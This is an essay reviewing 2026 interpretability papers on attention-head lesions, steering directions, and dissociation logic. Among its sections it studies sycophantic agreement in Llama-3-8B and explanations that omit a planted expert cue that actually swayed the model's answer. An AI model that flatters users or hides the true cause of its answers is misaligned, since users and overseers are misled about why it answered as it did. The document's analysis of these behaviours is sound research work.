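Earlier research had found induction heads, which copy text one token at a time. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears again, an induction head attends to the "ax" that followed it the first time and makes "ax" more likely. A concept head would instead copy the whole word at once.

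To find both kinds of head, Feucht and colleagues patched one head at a time. Their first prompt contained a run of random tokens and a name, then the same run again and the first token of the name. Their second prompt had different tokens in its first half, so the model had nothing to copy. They took a head's output just before the repeated name in the first prompt and inserted it at the same position in the second. If this made the name's second token more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole name. The size of the increase was the head's concept score. For the token score, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the increase in the probability of the very next token.

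The increases were tiny. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability by 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the second best, so the order of the lower-ranked heads depends on very small differences. But the two scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated in all four models, and the two rankings had mostly different heads at the top.

The lesion experiments used a different kind of prompt, a list of ten words followed by a second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised forms or exact copies. The researchers replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads with their averages over random documents and tested 1,024 prompts per task.

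| Model | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Meaning tasks fall, nonsense copying holds | Nonsense copying falls, meaning tasks hold |
| Llama-3-8b | Similar | Similar |
| OLMo-2-7b | Meaning tasks fall, and nonsense copying also suffers | Similar to Llama-2-7b |
| Pythia-6.9b | Meaning tasks fall much more than surface tasks | Nonsense copying falls, and so do meaning tasks |

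Both Llama models therefore show a double dissociation. In OLMo and Pythia, one of the two tasks that should be spared is impaired, a different one in each model. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation for Pythia, but they point out that it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, so its two routes may be partly fused. Some of OLMo's concept heads had high token scores earlier in training, which fits the idea that the routes separate gradually. Pythia's heads did not show this as clearly.

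The design answers several common objections. The researchers identified the concept heads by having the model copy names and then tested them on translation, so the selection method doesn't explain the lesion's effect on translation. The test of the token heads is less independent, since copying nonsense is close to the task used to identify them. The two lesions contained the same number of heads, so each serves as a control for the other, though an imperfect one because concept heads were concentrated in the early-to-middle layers and token heads were more likely to appear in late layers. Lesioning random heads from the same layers would be a useful additional control.

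In Llama-2-7b, ablating concept heads lowered the synonym score, so the score had room to fall despite its low baseline. The low baseline therefore does not explain why ablating token heads left the score unchanged. The separation also remained when word length was held constant, although it was weaker for single-token words.

The effects depended on the size of the lesion. In Llama-2-7b, the gap between performance on translation and nonsense copying was largest with about 80 heads removed, or 8% of the total. Removing just 32 token heads could make a model paraphrase text instead of copying it. Asked to repeat a sentence exactly, Llama-2-7b kept the content but dropped a phrase and rearranged others. Llama-3-8b turned four lines of Python into an equivalent single line. General damage would be unlikely to produce an accurate paraphrase. However, the other models' versions of the code were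 not equivalent to the original, and Pythia's paraphrases were poor until the researchers reduced the lesion to 16 heads.

Copying ordinary English words survived each lesion on its own, presumably because either route can do it. This may be the case Mueller described in 2024, in which two components are both active and each is enough to produce the answer. Ablating both sets together would test this. English copying should then fail, while a task that needs neither set should survive.

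Lesions alone could not separate concept heads from function-vector heads, which help a model work out what task its prompt is asking for. Translation suffers after a lesion to either set, because the model needs to know both which word to translate and which language to use. Copying the heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another gave a more detailed result:

| Heads copied | Meaning of the answer | Language of the answer |
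|---|---|---|
| Concept heads | Changes to match the other prompt | Stays the same |
| Function-vector heads | Stays the same | Changes to match the other prompt |

The researchers copied the concept heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about a different word. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". When they copied the function-vector heads' outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

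This second crossed pattern is less even than it looks in the table. Function-vector heads failed to switch the answer from Chinese to Italian, and concept heads worked least well for the set of languages where function-vector heads worked best. The two sets of heads also overlap, because in both Llama models the head with the highest concept score is also the top function-vector head. A cleaner test would leave that head out of both sets and use language pairs on which both interventions work.

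### What a model reports and what it chooses

Developers sometimes give language models personality questionnaires as an easy way to predict behaviour. This assumes that the same disposition controls both the answers and the behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested the assumption by steering four models and measuring their answers and their behaviour.

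Two games measured the model's behaviour. In one it decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other how far to pump up a balloon. Going further brings a higher reward but a greater risk of losing it. Two questionnaires measured self-report, one on general personality and one on willingness to take particular risks. The steering directions came from four sources. The first was descriptions of a risk-taking person, and the second was broad personality profiles that never mention risk. The third was the model's own choices in the games, with its activations when it chose more cards or pumps compared with those when it chose fewer. The fourth was explicit instructions to take or avoid risk in a game.

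They measured the difference between the results of adding each direction and subtracting it. The table shows the median difference, divided by the standard deviation of the differences that random directions produced. An effect counted only if it exceeded 3.5 on this scale.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
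| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |

The pattern is crossed. Directions from the two kinds of description passed the threshold in 31 of 40 tests of self-report and in none of 40 tests of behaviour, while directions from the model's own choices passed in all 16 tests of behaviour. The pattern is also crossed when the directions are compared on each measure, because own-choice directions affected behaviour more than description directions did and affected self-report less. The directions for behaviour and self-report were nearly at right angles, so the own-choice direction is not just a description direction with its sign reversed.

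To check whether the descriptions only gave weaker directions, the researchers steered at strengths from 0.5 to 8 times their unit. The average effect of the descriptions on behaviour never rose above 1.3.

They also combined a behaviour direction with a self-report direction. When both pointed towards risk, behaviour and self-report moved the same way in 91% of cases. When the self-report direction was reversed, they moved in opposite ways in 77% of cases; for example, the model might describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks. Together, these results form a reversed association, which is evidence against a single "risk-taking" quantity behind both scores, provided that each score only rises or only falls as that quantity increases. However, the percentages are based only on the direction of each change, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one.

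The own-choice effect on self-report had a median of 1.8 and an interval of 0.9 to 2.5, which excludes zero. The median is about a quarter of the effect of describing a risk-taker. Under the researchers' threshold, even an effect of 3.4 would have counted as no effect. The data support separate contributions with some spillover. The more a behaviour direction also moved self-report, the harder it was to make behaviour and self-report diverge.

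The word "behaviour" is also too broad. A direction built from one game kept only 7% of its effect on the other. A general tendency to take risks should carry over from cards to balloons much better than that, so the direction may represent something closer to "turn over more cards". The researchers tested whether it merely represented a preference for larger numbers. When they removed twelve directions for this and other shortcuts, including wording and response format, the own-choice directions kept 74% of their effect. Directions from explicit instructions, such as telling the model to flip as many cards as possible, had seemed to affect both behaviour and self-report, but they kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour.

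The two kinds of task still differ in format, because the model makes a decision in a game in one and rates a statement in the other. A fairer comparison would use a self-report question in the format of the game, such as how many cards the model thinks it would turn over. If the own-choice direction changed that answer as much as it changed the actual choice, the original result would reflect the rating format more than self-report.

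All of these results come from steering, so they don't show that an unsteered model relies on the same directions. To test that, a researcher could remove each direction without adding anything and see whether the model's choices stop tracking the risks in the game.

### One direction for sycophancy

Researchers often reduce sycophancy by steering with the difference between a model's activations when it disagrees and when it agrees. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, asked whether this steering also makes the model less willing to agree with true statements.

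Buchan presented both sides of 25 topics to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one conversation the user thinks cats are better than dogs, and in another the user thinks the reverse. A model that agrees with both is being sycophantic. Testing both sides helps avoid mistaking a stable preference for sycophancy. For example, the model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually disagreed with a user who preferred films, so it seemed to have a stable preference for books. On topics with a known answer, such as the shape of the Earth, Buchan could measure agreement with the correct side.

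Before steering, the model agreed with 93% of the statements on sycophantic topics and 96% of the correct factual ones. Steering cut the first by 89% and the second by 14%. In a separate test of different strengths, these were the rates of agreement:

| Steering strength | Sycophantic topics | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 78% |
| 2 | 9% | 72% |

Buchan calls this a dissociation, but factual agreement also fell, so the two impairments differ only in size. The real direction produced a difference of 75 percentage points between the two kinds of agreement, while a random direction produced a difference of only 7, so the result depends on the direction's content.

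The model's activations for the two kinds of agreement varied within largely distinct subspaces, which were less alike than those from random splits of the same data. Yet the steering direction projected almost equally onto both subspaces (a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97), so it seems puzzling that steering reduced sycophantic agreement so much more than the other kind.

One possible answer is that the model was closer to changing its mind about opinions than about facts. In this invented example, steering lowers the log-odds of a "yes" by 4 on both kinds of statement:

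| Statement | Log-odds of "yes" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| An opinion the user holds | 3 → −1 | 95% → 27% |
| A true fact | 6 → 2 | 99.8% → 88% |

The push is identical and the starting agreement rates are nearly the same, but the outcomes are very different. Buchan uses the similar starting rates to rule out a difference in how far agreement could fall. However, the starting log-odds could still differ, because near 100% even a large difference in log-odds barely changes the agreement rate. With 20 answers per statement, a true rate of 99.8% would usually be measured as 100%.

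Buchan's own data give this explanation some support. The size of the steering effect correlated closely with how readily the model agreed with both sides of a topic (r = 0.88, and 0.84 on 12 new topics), and he notes that this measure may reflect how shallow the agreement is. Recording the log-odds of "yes" and "no" on every item would test the idea directly. Alternatively, Buchan suggests, the effect of steering might grow differently as the model writes its answer, or the distinction might be represented in a few attention heads whose signals become diluted in the activations he measured.

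Agreement with facts also depended on the prompt. The original prompt asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. Under that prompt, the same direction at strength 1 lowered agreement with correct facts by only 3%, but under a neutral prompt it lowered agreement from 100% to 70%. The 3% figure is uncertain, because the test in the table used the friendly prompt at the same strength and found 78% agreement.

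A double dissociation would also require a second direction that lowers agreement with correct facts more than the first does, but leaves sycophantic agreement higher than the first does. A single tendency to say "yes" could not produce both results, because any push strong enough to overturn factual agreement about the shape of the Earth would already have overturned sycophantic agreement about cats and dogs.

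The researcher should also score the second direction on false statements, because two kinds of direction would pass the test on true statements but support different claims. A direction that makes the model disagree in general lowers agreement with both true and false statements, whereas one that disrupts factual knowledge should lower agreement with true statements and raise it with false ones. Researchers could start looking for the second kind in the part of the factual subspace that sycophantic agreement does not share.

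### Steering one behaviour and measuring another

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured on a larger scale how steering one behaviour affects others. He built directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models. He then steered with each direction and measured the other six behaviours. This gave 42 combinations, each tested at seven depths in every model, for a total of 1,176 measurements.

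Seven behaviours form 21 pairs, and each pair could show a double dissociation. Raj instead pooled the combinations to test whether the angle between two directions predicts how much steering with one affects the other's behaviour. The angle weakly predicted the sign of the effect (a rank correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted its size (0.04). As with the sentence features that Mueller, Lee and colleagues steered, having separate directions for two behaviours does not guarantee that steering with one leaves the other behaviour unchanged.

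The effects on other behaviours were small, averaging about 0.036 at the depth where they were largest and between 0.006 and 0.016 elsewhere, on a scale where 1 means the model always picks the answer showing the behaviour. When Raj steered towards or away from a behaviour at a strength chosen for that purpose, the average gain was 0.124. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different strengths, and an average over 42 combinations could hide a pair of behaviours that always change together. Publishing the full grid for each model, with all seven directions at one strength, would show which of the 21 pairs show a double dissociation.

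Raj also ran "specificity controls", which test a different kind of specificity. He compared the real directions with random ones and with directions built from the same examples after randomly swapping the positive and negative answers. These control directions had almost no effect on the target behaviour. So the content of a sycophancy direction matters for sycophancy, but the direction may still affect refusal.

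Raj chose steering strengths to limit the loss on three broad benchmarks to about 3 percentage points, but accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell by 10 points on average. With only 64 maths problems, the fall was clear in just 14 of 56 conditions, but it is another sign that broad benchmarks can miss side effects of steering.

The second result comes from written answers, which another language model scored from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour:

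| Behaviour | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rises steadily with steering strength. Hallucination increases whether Raj adds or subtracts the direction, so Shallice's argument would not apply to a crossed result involving this direction. Researchers who want to use the argument with steering should first plot each behaviour against several positive and negative strengths.

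### Attention heads that resemble brain activity

Parts of a language model sometimes respond to a task in ways that resemble human brain activity, and researchers often take this as a sign that the model and the brain work similarly. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested whether the attention heads that most resemble the brain are also the ones a model needs to complete abstract patterns, for example by recognising that AAABAAA continues with B.

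Electrical recordings from people doing this task showed how similar the brain's responses to each pair of patterns were. The researchers ranked heads by how well their outputs reproduced these similarities. A second ranking, which identifies function-vector heads, used how much patching in a head's output raised the probability of the correct answer. A third used how consistently a head represented each pattern across languages and answer formats. The researchers then zeroed more and more heads from each ranking in 17 models and compared the damage with the average from zeroing five random sets of the same size.

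| Heads removed | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Heads that represent the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Heads that resemble brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Pinier and colleagues write that resemblance to the brain and causal importance "dissociate". They have good evidence that one is a poor guide to the other, since the correlation between the two scores across the heads of each model averaged only 0.017. But this is not a double dissociation, because the table reports the lesions' effects on only one task. Those effects could arise if both sets of heads contribute to one ability and the function-vector heads contribute more.

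A double dissociation would also need a second task on which removing the brain-like heads does more damage than removing the function-vector heads, and this evidence is missing. The researchers looked for a similar result with novelty heads, their name for the brain-like heads that attended to the odd one out, such as the B in AAABAAA. Removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random heads, so they might have been specialised for something else. In Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers tried eight more tasks, including retrieving information, working out what a pronoun refers to, and continuing prose. On seven of them, removing novelty heads again did less damage than a typical random removal, and on prose the damage was within the random range. Each task had heads whose removal badly impaired it, so the tasks were sensitive enough to show an effect.

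Removing chosen heads can do less harm than removing random ones. A random 15% of a model's heads will include about 15% of its most important heads. If the heads chosen by the novelty ranking include fewer, removing them does less harm. The random sets were not matched to the chosen heads by layer, so layer differences might also contribute. Other heads may also be able to take over from the novelty heads.

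A noisy brain score could also make the brain-like heads look unimportant. The score is based on only 28 comparisons between patterns. If noise scrambles the ranking, removing the top-ranked heads becomes more like removing random ones, even if the heads that truly resemble the brain are essential. Repeating the ranking with recordings from other participants would show how stable it is.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

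Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a sentence saying that an expert chose option C, which is wrong. The model answers C but doesn't mention the expert when asked why. *What Would Falsify It?* studied whether the part of the computation that produces the explanation still uses this cue. The cue made models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong option. In three of the four models, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and in the fourth, 6.4% did.

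The cue therefore changes the answer and rarely appears in the explanation, which looks like a single dissociation. But the explanation might use the cue without mentioning it, so the cue's absence from the text does not show that the explanation was unaffected. The experiments inside the model could not show the converse dissociation, in which the explanation changes and the answer does not, because the researchers held the answer fixed while they altered the computation behind the explanation.

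The study concentrates on a single target cell and asks what would count as evidence that the cue affects the explanation. A classifier could recover the cue from the model's activations very accurately, but this doesn't show that the explanation depends on it. Changing the activations along the cue's direction might alter the explanation, but so might many other changes. The proposed standard subtracts the effect of a control:

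specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0)

Here Δ(I_C) is the effect of intervening on the direction that represents the cue. Δ(I_0) is the effect of intervening on a control direction, which the researchers obtained with the same procedure after scrambling the labels for which option the cue named. The control direction should carry no information about the cue, so Δ(I_0) shows how large an effect the procedure alone can produce.

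A control of this kind can be much stricter than a random direction. In this invented example, the cue's direction has an effect of 1.00:

| Control | Effect of the control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Direction from scrambled labels | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The first comparison suggests that almost all of the effect is specific to the cue, while the second suggests that less than a third is. In the model with the largest effect, the cue's direction also clearly outperformed a random direction matched to the typical variation in the activations, but the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of its effect. The study's rule required the scrambled share to be reliably below 50%, so the result did not count as evidence.

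When the researchers used patching to copy activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage, the model's output moved by 0.194 on their scale. It moved by 0.189 when the activations came from a run in which the expert had named a different option. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations, regardless of which option the expert had named.

Scrambled labels do not always produce such large effects. Raj's directions from randomly swapped answers did almost nothing. But the random directions in Kocielnik and colleagues' threshold and the single one in Buchan's control could not detect an effect that comes from the fitting procedure. For the risk-taking games, a scrambled-label control would use a direction from the model's own choices after randomly reassigning which situations count as "more cards" and which as "fewer".

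One model, Llama-3.2-1B, did meet the standard on one measure, after the cue's representation was replaced with that of a different cue. This result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the real and scrambled directions changed the activations by different amounts, so the real one may have had more effect partly because it made a larger edit. Second, the model's answer was always the option in the original cue, so switching the cue changed which option the expert had named and also made the expert disagree with the answer. A researcher could separate these two changes by fixing the answer at a third option that neither cue names, so that the expert disagrees with the answer in both conditions.
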